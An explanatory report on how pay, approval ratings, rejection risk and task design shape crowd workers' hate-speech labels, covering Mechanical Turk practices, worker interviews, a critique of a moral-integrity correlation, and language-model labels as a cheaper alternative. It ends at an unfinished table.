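# How pay, approval ratings and fear of rejection shape crowd workers' content-moderation labels

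## How moderation labels are bought from crowd workers

Content moderation means deciding which online posts a platform allows and which it hides or removes. Social networks do part of this work with classifiers, programs that assign each post a category such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled, usually thousands of them, and its makers check it against further labelled posts. Some labels come from platforms' own moderators. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own jobs, describes moderation in *Our Methodology* as a kind of labelling whose results train hate-speech detectors. Many other labels come from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay through a crowdwork platform, usually as contractors.

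The platform that supplied much of this labour let buyers see each label before deciding whether to pay for it. A worker who needed the money therefore had to judge both whether a post was hateful and which answer the buyer would accept. When those answers differed, the dataset could record the worker's guess at the buyer's opinion instead of the worker's own.

### From a post to a classifier

Suppose someone writes on a social network: "Another woman driver, another dented bumper. Take all their licences away." A research team collects this post and thousands of others to build a hate-speech classifier. The team is the requester, which means the company or researcher who posts the tasks, writes the instructions and decides whether to accept the work.

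Until September 2026 the team might well have used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005. It would have posted a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which Amazon's *FAQs* define as a single, self-contained task that a worker completes for a reward. As the requester, the team would have written the definition of hate speech and set the reward and time limit. The reward was a piece rate, paid for each completed task however long it took. Amazon advertised this "pay-per-task model" as a way to cut costs, and listed content moderation among the "more subjective tasks" on offer. Workers complete such tasks quickly. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of misogynistic tweets, 109 workers spent an average of 14.3 seconds on each tweet, or about 250 tweets an hour.

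Several workers, often three, label each post because one person's view of a borderline case is a weak basis for a dataset. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) covers 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse. In seven of them, a post typically had three labellers or fewer. Suppose two of our three workers mark the woman-driver post "not hateful" and the third marks it "hateful".

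The requester then reviews the work and either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it. On Mechanical Turk, workers were not paid for rejected work. CloudResearch, a company that sold research tools for the platform, warned requesters that rejection also lowered a worker's approval rating, the share of the worker's reviewed tasks that requesters had accepted. This rating was a common test for who could take new tasks. Requesters had 30 days to decide, and Amazon took no part in the decision. Amazon's list of grounds for rejection included the requester's belief that the answer was wrong. That ground is reasonable when the task is to copy a phone number from a receipt, but with the woman-driver post, it lets the requester's opinion of a joke determine whether the worker gets paid.

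Few requesters can read thousands of labels, so they check a sample. They do this by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the requester has decided in advance. According to Amazon's *Assignment Review Policies*, a requester could supply an answer key and a threshold, and Mechanical Turk would automatically score the gold questions and approve or reject the work. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* gives an example with 15 photos whose answers are unknown and five whose answers are known. A worker must get four of the five right for approval.

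Another automatic check compared workers with each other. In an example from Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, three workers describe a garment. Two write "coat" and one writes "sweater", so "coat" becomes the agreed answer. The worker who wrote "sweater" gets an agreement score of 66 per cent because they matched the others on two of the three questions that produced an agreed answer. A requester could set a score below which the system rejected work without anyone looking at it. In moderation, a worker who sincerely found the woman-driver post hateful would get a lower score if most of the others disagreed. The documentation gives no figures for how many requesters rejected work this way, but workers could not rule it out.

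After review, the requester combines the labels, usually by majority vote, so the post gets the label that most workers gave it. Our post goes into the dataset as "not hateful", and the published version often omits the dissenting label.

To show how far the workers agreed, requesters commonly report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between labellers in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The formula is

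α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed between labels on the same post, and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Suppose workers mark 30 per cent of all posts as hateful. Two labels drawn at random from the whole pile would then differ about 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If two labels on the same post differ 21 per cent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.42, or 0.5.

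Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends a value of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Hate-speech labels rarely come close. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) found values from 0.18 to 0.29 when people judged tweets about refugees in Europe. *SGHateCheck* (2024) reports 0.46 for a later dataset of about 20,000 Twitter and Gab posts, labelled on Mechanical Turk by workers with high approval ratings. In the misogyny study, alpha fell to 0.086 when workers also had to name the type of hate speech.

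A low alpha makes a dataset look bad, which gives requesters a reason to want agreement and workers a reason to supply it. But alpha measures only whether labels match, so it is equally high whether three workers share a view of a post or make the same guess about what the requester wants.

In the last step, the labels are used to train or test a classifier. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, did both with German TikTok comments. Six workers from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, labelled 5,000 comments for hostility to immigrants. The team used 3,800 of these, with one label each, as training data. The other 1,200 had three or six labels each, which the team combined by majority vote and used to tune and test the classifiers. A classifier learns mistakes from wrong training labels, and wrong test labels cause its correct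 answers to be counted as errors.

### Applying a definition or giving an opinion

Whether workers should follow the requester's view depends on the task. Röttger and colleagues call a task prescriptive if workers are meant to apply the requester's definition, and descriptive if they are meant to give their own view. A social network that trains a classifier to enforce its own rules needs a prescriptive task, because it wants one policy applied the same way everywhere. A descriptive task suits a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ.

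In either task, a worker's own label is the one they would give if only their own judgement counted. The expected label is the one they believe the requester will accept. An override happens when the two differ and the worker gives the expected label.

Suppose a worker takes the woman-driver post for a stale joke and would label it "not hateful" herself. In a prescriptive task, the guidelines might count any call to strip a protected group of a legal right as hate speech. The post makes such a call, however jokingly, so she overrides her own view and marks it "hateful", as the job requires. If she had stuck to her own view, the classifier would have learned a different policy from the one its owner wanted.

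If the same worker sees the same post in a descriptive task, the correct answer is "not hateful", because that is what she thinks. But she may mark it "hateful" because she reasons that a team paying for hate-speech labels wants hate speech found, or that the other two workers will choose "hateful" to be safe. The dataset then records a belief she does not hold, and no one can tell this from the label.

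Röttger and colleagues tested how much the wording of a task changes the labels. They hired 60 workers in Britain through Mechanical Turk, split them at random into three groups of 20, and gave every group the same 200 tweets. They deliberately chose hard cases, tweets on which earlier labellers had split two to one. The first group read a descriptive prompt, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with an instruction to disregard what other people might think. The second read a prescriptive one, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with an instruction to disregard their own feelings and a link to detailed guidelines. The third read the prescriptive question with a one-sentence definition of hate speech as speech that is abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members.

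| Group | Average agreement between workers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive prompt | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive prompt, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive prompt, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The detailed guidelines brought workers' labels close together. The short definition did not, and the workers who had it disagreed on much the same tweets as workers giving their opinions. Because each worker saw only one prompt, the figures show that labels converged but not which workers put aside a different view. Workers were also paid unusually well, at £16 an hour or more.

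The short-definition group matters most for the question of pressure, because much real moderation labelling resembles it. Of the 11 datasets in their survey, Röttger and colleagues could not clearly place two of the best known, by Talat and Hovy (2016) and by Davidson and colleagues (2017), on either side. One of Talat and Hovy's criteria was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves the worker to decide what counts as problematic. When instructions leave a decision open like this, a worker can give an honest opinion or guess what the requester wants, and users of the finished dataset cannot tell which.

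Deference to the requester can also distort labels in prescriptive tasks. A worker may read the definition carefully and conclude that it does not cover a post, but still expect the requester to want "hateful", perhaps because that seemed to be the right answer to an earlier gold question. If the worker gives the expected label, it contradicts both the definition and the worker's own view. Deference helps a prescriptive dataset only to the extent that the worker's guess about what the requester wants matches the guidelines.

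Definitions also differ enough between projects that requesters sometimes pay to have the same posts labeled again. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, human raters relabeled existing English, French and Greek test posts to fit the study's definition. The original Greek dataset had more tweets labeled positive because it was designed to collect offensive speech in general.

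### After Mechanical Turk

Much of the research on how pay and review affect labels took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed in 2026. Amazon stopped admitting new customers on 30 July, announced the closure on 25 August, and shut the service on 30 September. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who once relied on the platform for full-time work, reports that only a fraction of users saw the closure banner and that most of the workers she met heard the news from each other. Amazon's email came two days later and asked them to update their payment details. Under Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters could still reject finished work until 30 October, after which any work they had neither approved nor rejected counted as approved.

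Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment," and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted that the company named no official replacement. Amazon also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, its service for producing training data, which had also stopped taking new customers in July. Amazon's documentation for Ground Truth lists an outside vendor or the customer's own staff as the other sources of labels.

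Work had been moving from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to other platforms for years. Krista Pawloski, a long-time worker and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as the competitors that took Amazon's share in her In These Times article, *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) adds Scale AI and notes that the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert labelling, whereas Amazon sold tasks at a few cents each. In *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, Lee (2026) told University of Nebraska researchers to plan a move and update their ethics approvals, but did not suggest where to go.

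CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) directs former Mechanical Turk customers to the company's own platform, Connect AI, and lists content moderation among its uses. The page is advertising, but it shows which practices survive. Researchers still rate participants, and participants now rate studies too. The page also describes projects that collect several reviews of each item, keep those that agree and send the disagreements out for another round. Mechanical Turk's rejection rules ended when the platform did. Findings about them apply to another platform to the extent that buyers there can still withhold pay or future work from someone whose answer looks wrong, and platforms differ on this.

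### Labels from language models

The larger change is that requesters may no longer need people for most of the labels. Hakimi and colleagues compared the two sources directly by giving GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since succeeded by stronger ones, the same two yes-or-no questions as their Prolific workers. The questions were whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The model labelled 25,974 comments for $28, while the 3,800 human training labels cost $316.

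The team then trained four small language models as classifiers on each set and graded them against the human majority labels. Three of the four did better when trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels. In the clearest case, the scores were 0.771 with GPT-5.2 labels and 0.726 with human labels on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives hostile and harmless comments equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The fourth did better with human labels, scoring 0.740 against 0.718. When each source supplied 3,800 training labels, three classifiers did about equally well with either source and one did better with GPT-5.2 labels, so much of the advantage came from how many labels the money could buy.

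The workers confirmed only 61 per cent of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as anti-immigrant, and the model flagged comments about border control far more often than people did. Classifiers trained on the model's labels gave a stated confidence above 0.9 in 11 to 30 per cent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss more of the errors from classifiers trained on the model's labels.

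This comparison covers one task in one language and does not measure how much of the industry has switched, but it makes paying people for bulk training labels hard to justify on cost alone. Some of the labels that requesters bought as human judgement already came from language models that workers used to complete their tasks. Hakimi and colleagues still reserve evaluation for people, and their own comparison depends on it because every score above measures agreement with a human majority. *Explain the Flag* also relied on human raters for its test posts.

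With fewer human labels, each one therefore matters more, and the terms on which people produce them still matter. Hakimi and colleagues paid workers £9 an hour regardless of their speed or whether the researchers accepted their answers, so a worker lost no pay for labelling a comment differently from the other five.

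## Interviews with hate-speech labellers about pay, instructions and values

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Danula Hettiachchi and colleagues watched nine Mechanical Turk workers label tweets aimed at women and interviewed them about the reasons for their choices. In the other part of the study, 109 different workers labelled tweets and then filled in questionnaires about their morals, personality and attitudes to women.

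Hettiachchi and colleagues concluded that, for most of the nine workers they interviewed, earning money by meeting the requester's expectations outweighed personal values. They also saw support for this in the questionnaires, where workers who scored higher on "moral integrity" agreed less often with expert labels. The interview evidence is fairly clear, though limited to a few people, but the questionnaire result is much less reliable because it may come from a scoring error.

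### Why most of the nine put instructions first

Each interview took about 45 minutes by video call and paid $15. In the first half, workers talked about their previous crowd work. In the second, they shared their screens, labelled tweets and explained their reasons. Six men and three women took part, the youngest under 30 and the oldest over 60. Four had used the platform for more than four years and two for less than one. To sign up, workers had to be in the United States, have completed more than 1,000 tasks and have an approval rating above 95 per cent.

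All nine labellers used Mechanical Turk mainly for the money. One man (P-3) joined when one of his three sources of income shrank. Most also put the requester's instructions ahead of their own views, and several said they did so because they needed to get paid.

P-9, a man under 30, linked his labelling to pay most bluntly. He thought hate speech was too vague a category and suspected it was a cover for censorship, but he kept that opinion out of his work. "Being subjective is a big no-no for me on MTurk," he said, because many requesters used subjective criteria to refuse payment for whole batches. He said he would do what his "overlord" wanted, collect the money and move on.

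P-8, a woman in her forties with more than four years on the platform, said requesters usually explained what they counted as hate speech. She did not always agree with them, she said, "but uh, you follow the rules". She copied long guidelines into a notebook, because a worker who ignored them could have the task rejected or get no more work from that requester.

Workers had reasons besides fear to follow requesters' guidelines. P-4, who had been on the platform for less than a year, said requesters "are not looking for my opinion" and wanted their data sorted by their own guidelines. She was getting real money for the job, took it seriously, and did not want to "screw up someone's data set". P-8 also felt that whoever pays for the labels should get what they pay for. Someone with P-4's attitude might well follow the guidelines even if the requester could not withhold payment, but P-9 might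 not. Guaranteed pay would therefore probably change only some workers' labels.

Following the rules suits a prescriptive task only if the rules are detailed enough. P-1 and P-4 responded differently when they weren't. P-1 said that if a task told him only to annotate hate speech, he would ask himself what he thought hate speech was, but if it supplied a definition, he would use that. P-4 felt uncomfortable when the first set of tweets came with little guidance, and said she would normally message the requester for more. She had learned to do this from earlier jobs, in which requesters gave too little guidance and then rejected the labels. P-4 would thus try to find out which label the requester expected, and would have to guess if the requester never replied.

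### Workers who held their ground

P-6, a man in his sixties with more than four years on the platform, was the clearest exception. He believed his experience and standing gave him "a bit of power in the system" to take his own view. He assumed requesters were paying partly for his life experience, and he dropped tasks that conflicted with his values. A long record does give some protection, because one rejection barely changes an approval rating built on tens of thousands of tasks.

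P-8, the woman who followed rules she disagreed with, also told the interviewer that she sometimes put her values above the instructions. "Sometimes I get in trouble for it, but I think it's worth it," she said. The two statements are consistent if she followed the instructions on most posts and overrode them on the few she cared about most. In that case, whether workers override instructions would depend on how strongly they feel about a particular post as well as how badly they need the money.

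Length of service does not explain who resisted. P-1 and P-2 had also been on the platform for more than four years, and both said they relied on the instructions. Four long-serving workers are also too few to test for a pattern.

Interviews with nine people can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, and the published account quotes only seven of them. Participants also needed a 95 per cent approval rating, so anyone whose independent labels had led to many rejections could not have signed up. P-6 and P-8 may have felt free to disagree because disagreeing had so far led to few rejections.

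The interviewer also represented a requester who was paying the workers. "I follow the instructions" was therefore the safe answer, and the interviews may exaggerate how obedient workers are. P-9's remark about his overlord suggests that at least one of them spoke freely.

The researchers also did not vary pay or approval ratings. P-9 believed that the risk of losing payment kept his opinions out of his labels, but nobody tested whether his labels would change if his payment were guaranteed. Hettiachchi and colleagues list approval ratings among the pressures on workers, but the workers they quote talk about refused payment, rejected tasks and lost future work, and none mentions the rating by name. P-9's reasoning applies only to platforms where buyers can still refuse payment.

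### Missing context, free speech and mood

Even workers trying to follow the instructions have to decide what to do when the instructions do not settle a case. All nine interviewees found it hard to judge a tweet without the surrounding conversation or any information about the sender and recipient. P-8 used social media very little and looked up unfamiliar terms on sites such as Urban Dictionary. P-1 and P-4 scanned for particular words. P-2 reread the passage that had caught his eye and went back to the criteria if he was still unsure.

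P-3 found one tweet very aggressive, though it did not bother him personally. He wanted a third category for borderline cases, but the task offered only "hate speech" and "not hate speech". He settled on "hate speech", and the dataset would not show that he had hesitated.

Several workers' views about free speech made them more likely to choose "not hate speech". P-3 thought people should be able to say nearly anything short of a threat, and wanted clear evidence that the writer hated the person or group. P-4 also favoured allowing offensive speech, and pointed out that American law on the subject differs from other countries' law. P-8 preferred to train the future classifier to allow some leeway, because people sometimes cause offence by accident. P-6, by contrast, marked borderline tweets as hateful out of caution, reasoning that nobody should keep saying things that make others uncomfortable.

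These are all workers' own judgements, and they mattered most where the instructions left room for them. But earlier requesters can shape those judgements. P-4 said that past tasks had "conditioned" her to think that true hate speech should involve a call to violence, or at least something worse than political incorrectness. After enough such tasks, the label she had learned to give might become the one she would freely choose. She would then feel no conflict and could honestly tell an interviewer that she wasn't setting her own view aside, even though she was applying one requester's definition to another requester's posts.

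Some variation was unrelated to requesters. P-3 said his answers depended partly on his mood. On a day when he was fed up with "how sensitive the whole world is", he might choose "not hate speech" for a tweet he would otherwise mark as hateful. P-4 had found earlier hate-speech jobs so draining that she had to leave her computer about every 30 minutes, which she did not need to do with other tasks. A test for override that asks a worker to label the same post twice would have to allow for changes like these.

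### How 109 workers labelled the tweets

Workers say they put the instructions first, but those in the larger group agreed little on their labels. Each of the 109 labelled 30 tweets, for a total of 3,270 labels. In the first round of 15 tweets, they chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech". In the second round, with another 15 tweets, they could also specify the type of hate speech: threats and violent abuse, sexualised abuse, other objectifying speech, other contemptuous speech, or other hate speech. The instructions described each category and gave two example tweets.

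The tweets came from a pool of 140 that mentioned one of seven authors, journalists and activists who had agreed to take part. Two of the researchers had labelled 14,000 tweets, and a third, an expert on anti-discrimination and media law, reviewed their labels and made the final decisions. The pool consisted of all 50 tweets the team judged hateful and 90 chosen at random from the rest. The team's "accuracy" figures measure how often workers agreed with these expert labels. The researchers caution that expert opinion is not the same as truth when definitions of hate speech differ.

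Krippendorff's alpha was 0.149 in the first round, which means workers disagreed about 85 per cent as often as they would have by chance. In the second round, alpha was 0.161 when all five kinds of hate speech were counted as one, and 0.086 for the exact category. Of the 38 labels workers gave to the tweets that the experts had classed as threats or violent abuse, only nine named that category.

Workers agreed less than one might expect, given that most of the interviewees said they followed the instructions. A short description and two examples leave it unclear how to label many tweets, much as the one-sentence definition did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Haste may also have contributed to the disagreement.

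Accuracy also differed with workers' politics.

| Political leaning | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round | Tweets marked hateful, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (39 workers) | 70.3% | 68.7% | 45.4% |
| Centre (23 workers) | 57.5% | 52.5% | 62.1% |
| Right (47 workers) | 62.6% | 53.6% | 68.1% |

In both rounds, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts significantly more often than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Men and women were about equally accurate, although in the first round women marked 42.4 per cent of tweets as hateful and men marked 31.4 per cent.

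The less accurate political groups erred by marking too many tweets as hateful. The experts considered 90 of the 140 tweets harmless, so a worker who labelled everything "not hate speech" would have scored about 64 per cent, which is higher than the average for centre and right-leaning workers in both rounds. Anything that makes workers choose "hate speech" more often will therefore tend to lower their accuracy, which affects how the questionnaires should be interpreted.

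### The moral-integrity result

After labelling, the 109 workers answered 86 questionnaire items. Twenty came from the Moral Identity Questionnaire (Black and Reynolds, 2016), which has two scales. "Moral self" measures how closely people identify with moral values, and "moral integrity" measures how much they care about acting on their principles. The other items covered personality and sexism, including "benevolent sexism", the belief that women have special virtues and need protection.

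The table gives rank correlations over both rounds. A value of 1 means the workers fall in the same order on both measures, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Questionnaire score | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with share of tweets marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity | −0.607 | 0.567 |
| Benevolent sexism | −0.467 | 0.477 |
| Extraversion | −0.271 | 0.226 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.350 | −0.428 |
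| Moral self | 0.384 | −0.312 |
| Agreeableness | 0.459 | −0.435 |

Hettiachchi and colleagues use the interviews to explain the figure of −0.607. They argue that workers have to suppress their own values to follow the instructions and agree with the experts. People with high moral integrity find this harder because they want their actions to match their principles, so they score lower on accuracy.

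This explanation doesn't fit well with the values that workers described. The high scorers in the table marked more tweets as hateful, so if they were acting on their principles, those principles must have favoured a broad view of hate speech. Most of the interviewees who talked about their principles favoured free speech and a narrow view. The interviewees were different people from the 109, so this does not refute the explanation, but the interviews support it less than the researchers suggest.

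A person of high integrity might also feel bound to follow guidelines they had accepted payment to apply, and P-4 talked about her work in much this way. Acting on one's principles doesn't have to mean applying one's own definition of hate speech.

The wording of the scale raises a more basic doubt. *Psychometric properties of Persian version of Black & Reynolds's Moral Identity Questionnaire* (Abbasi-Asl, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) lists the items and explains the scoring. The integrity items describe lapses. One is that taking a little money is fine if nobody notices, and another is that lying and cheating are simply things one has to do in this world. *Moral Identity Questionnaire predicts prosocial behavior better than the Moral Identity Scale* (Tissot, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2022) quotes one about going along "with a group decision, even if I know it is morally wrong".

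Agreeing with such statements indicates low integrity, so researchers must reverse the answers to all twelve integrity items before adding them up. On a six-point scale, a 6 for "strongly agree" becomes a 1. The eight moral-self items need no reversal because they express good intentions. Hettiachchi and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the integrity items. If they did not, their "high integrity" workers are the ones who agreed most with excuses for lying and stealing. Reversing every item would then reverse the ranking of workers, and the correlation with accuracy would become +0.607.

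Several results suggest such a mistake. In other studies, people who score high on one of the two moral scales tend to score high on the other. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 among Iranian students, and Tissot and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 among Belgian students and 0.66 among British adults recruited through Prolific. Among the 109 Mechanical Turk workers, however, higher scores on one scale were associated with higher accuracy, and higher scores on the other with lower accuracy.

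That is possible, but it limits how closely the two scales could have been related. If moral self correlates with accuracy at 0.384 and integrity correlates with accuracy at −0.607, the correlation between the two scales can be no higher than

(0.384 × −0.607) + √((1 − 0.384²) × (1 − 0.607²)) ≈ 0.50

Both student results fall below this ceiling, but the Prolific result of 0.66 does not, and Prolific's participants resemble Mechanical Turk workers more closely than students do. Reversing the sign of the integrity score raises the ceiling to about 0.97, well above all three results.

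Results for other traits also suggest that the integrity scores may have been reversed. *Moral Identity Questionnaire (MIQ)* (Alabèrnia-Segura, Feixas and Gallardo-Pujol, 2023), a validation of the Spanish version, found higher integrity scores among humbler people and lower scores among those with more psychopathic traits. *Russian-Language Version of the Moral Identity Questionnaire* (Sychev and Protasova, 2023) found that people with a stronger moral identity tended to be more agreeable and less inclined to cheat in academic work. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, agreeable and conscientious people were more accurate. Reversed integrity scores would mean that honest workers also agreed with the experts more often, which is a simpler result than honest workers doing worse while agreeable and conscientious ones did better.

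### Careless answers and yes-saying

If the integrity scale were left unreversed, careless answers could also produce the whole pattern. Most people describe themselves as decent on these questionnaires. On a five-point scale, the Prolific participants in Tissot and colleagues averaged 4.34 for moral self and 4.17 for integrity after reversal, or about 1.8 for integrity before reversal. Someone who clicks at random will average about 3 on both, and so will score lower than an attentive worker on moral self and higher on unreversed integrity.

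Suppose the same person labels tweets at random. In the first round, they mark half the tweets as hateful and agree with the experts about half the time. In the second round, five of the six options are kinds of hate speech, so they mark five tweets in six as hateful and agree with the experts on only about 40 per cent. Careless workers would therefore seem to have high "integrity" and a low moral self, and they would label many tweets as hateful with poor accuracy, especially in the second round.

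The data partly match this. The correlation between integrity and the share of tweets marked hateful rose from 0.368 in the first round to 0.614 in the second. The correlation between conscientiousness and accuracy also rose, from 0.175 to 0.381. But accuracy became less strongly correlated with two other traits, which we would not expect if carelessness were the only cause. The correlation went from −0.446 to −0.364 for benevolent sexism and from −0.327 to −0.152 for extraversion.

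The researchers tried to remove inattentive workers by putting two attention checks among the tweets and excluding the nine people who failed at least one. The whole job took 18.4 minutes on average, including a little over seven for the tweets. That left about 11 minutes for the instructions, the 86 questionnaire items and a few questions about the worker's background, or less than eight seconds per item. The average worker had time to read short statements, but a minority may have gone too fast to read them. If those workers answered everything at random, they could have created sizeable correlations in a group of 109.

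Yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they are about, is another possible explanation, but it explains less than random clicking does. It would raise unreversed integrity scores and could raise scores for benevolent sexism and extraversion. A yes-sayer might also be quick to answer "yes" when asked whether a tweet is hateful. Workers who scored higher on any of the three did mark more tweets as hateful and were less accurate. But a yes-sayer would also agree with the moral-self items, and workers who scored high on moral self marked fewer tweets as hateful. Benevolent sexism may also have an effect of its own, since Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that people who think women need protection may see attacks on women in more tweets.

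Both rival explanations hold only if the researchers did not reverse-score the integrity items. If they did, careless workers and yes-sayers would have had low integrity scores as well as low accuracy, and the correlation would have been positive. The correlation of −0.607 would then be a real and surprising result, and suppressed values would remain one possible reason for it.

The researchers could largely resolve the scoring question by publishing the correlation between the two moral scales in their sample. A strongly negative correlation would indicate that they had not reverse-scored the integrity items. But even correct scoring would not show whether anyone suppressed their values. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask workers which label they would freely give each tweet and which label they thought the requester wanted, then compare both with the label they submitted.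 Without those answers, the study's evidence that workers suppressed their values is what workers such as P-8 and P-9 said about their own work.

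## What payment per task does to labels

Several workers interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues worried that a requester would refuse to pay them. But even workers who are sure of being paid have a reason to hurry, whether or not they care what the requester thinks, because a piece rate pays the same for a label that takes five seconds as for one that takes a minute. A hurried label may not reflect the worker's considered view or the requester's.

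### How seconds become wages

Suppose a requester pays 5 cents a label. A worker who takes 15 seconds over each post completes 240 an hour and earns $12. A worker who takes 45 seconds completes 80 and earns $4. In general,

hourly wage = 3,600 × pay per label ÷ seconds per label

Fifteen seconds per label is a realistic pace, close to the average in the misogyny study. At that pace, a worker who spends an extra 30 seconds on the woman-driver post gives up two other labels, worth 10 cents in total, to get one 5-cent label right.

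The formula leaves out the unpaid time workers spend finding a job and reading its instructions. If this takes five minutes for a batch of 100 labels, the worker who takes 15 seconds per label earns $5 in half an hour, or $10 an hour. For a batch of 20, she earns $1 in ten minutes, or $6 an hour. Reading the guidelines carefully therefore lowers a worker's hourly wage most when the batch is small.

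For *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), Hara, Adams and colleagues used a browser plug-in to record 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

Yet the average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed work. Part of the gap arose because low-paying requesters posted far more tasks. Workers also spent almost a third of their recorded time (45,778 of 143,981 hours) on tasks that they returned unfinished, for no pay. If our 15-second worker lost time at that rate, her $12 an hour would fall to about $8. That share is probably too high, because a few very long tasks, perhaps pages that workers had left open, make up much of the total. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds, but the mean was more than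 six minutes. Rejected work took up less than 1 per cent of the time in the records that showed an outcome, although a worker could also lose future tasks because of a rejection.

Median earnings were $1.26 an hour for transcription and other content creation, but $8.94 for a category that included sorting images, rating articles and evaluating videos. Moderation is more like rating articles than transcription, so the overall median may understate what moderation paid.

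Skill also affected earnings. Du and Lease (2023), in *Voices of Workers*, analysed a Mechanical Turk forum. One worker there estimated that people without the right scripts might make $4 a day while skilled users made $40 in the same time. Another wrote, "We measure our lives by the minute." Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, collected earlier estimates for several platforms, which ranged from under $1 to around $5 an hour.

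These figures are all historical. The best evidence of pay on the remaining platforms is what researchers say they pay. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with help from a language model, paid workers the $12 an hour that Prolific recommended, and raised the payment if the job took longer than expected. That rate is nearly seven times the median in the Mechanical Turk records, but it applies to a single job and doesn't count the time between jobs.

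An hourly rate also does little to slow workers down if the requester converts it into a fixed sum. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a survey designed to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. Anyone who finished in half the time earned $30 an hour. Pay on Prolific is much better, but workers there still earn more per hour by working faster whenever the sum is fixed in advance.

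### Reading less of the post and the guidelines

Workers can label faster by scanning posts for slurs instead of reading them, and two interviewed workers, P-1 and P-4, said they looked for particular words. Workers who scan will get many posts right, but they will miss the woman-driver post if the guidelines count it as hateful, because it contains no slur. They might also mark a post as hateful when it quotes an insult only to condemn it. Nobody has measured whether workers scan more when the pay is lower, and P-1 and P-4 might do it at any wage.

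Long definitions also slow workers down. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 Prolific workers to sort 100 photographs of building entrances into "barrier-free" and "not barrier-free" for a wheelchair user. Some workers were told only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help, while others had detailed rules about steps, kerbs and ramps. Workers with the detailed rules took 2.95 seconds per image, compared with 2.56 for the others. At a fixed price per image, the extra time would lower the hourly wage by 13 per cent. These rules were only a few lines long and stayed on the screen, so a worker who keeps going back to several pages of hate-speech guidelines would lose more pay.

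Workers also seem to make poor use of definitions that are in front of them. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Prolific workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors among the figures. Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors in which digits were wrong, but 31 per cent of those they could spot only by applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen. Some may not have read the definitions, and others may have misunderstood them.

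### Choosing the answer with fewer questions

Many labelling forms ask for more detail after one answer than after another. Suppose a worker who marks a post "hateful" must then say which group it attacks and how severe it is, while one who marks it "not hateful" goes straight to the next post. If a "not hateful" label takes 15 seconds and a "hateful" label takes 30, a worker paid 5 cents per label earns $12 an hour for "not hateful" and $6 for "hateful".

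Survey researchers call this problem motivated misreporting. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* describes it as giving incorrect answers to shorten an interview. In a 2014 study, Eckman, Frauke Kreuter and colleagues compared people's survey answers with administrative records. When follow-up questions came straight after each "yes", respondents learned to say "no". But when Eckman and Ruben Bach analysed data from more than 10,000 people who took part in four rounds of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, they found that people tended to give better answers over time.

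Beck and colleagues tested the same idea in labelling. Half of their workers only had to click "incorrect" when they thought the AI's figure was wrong, and the other half also had to type in the right one. The workers who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also changed fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others. Saving effort changed the kinds of error in the data without lowering overall accuracy. A moderation dataset could lean towards "not hateful" in the same way and still have an acceptable accuracy score.

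The closest evidence from content moderation is about question layout. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 Prolific workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet for each layout.

| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
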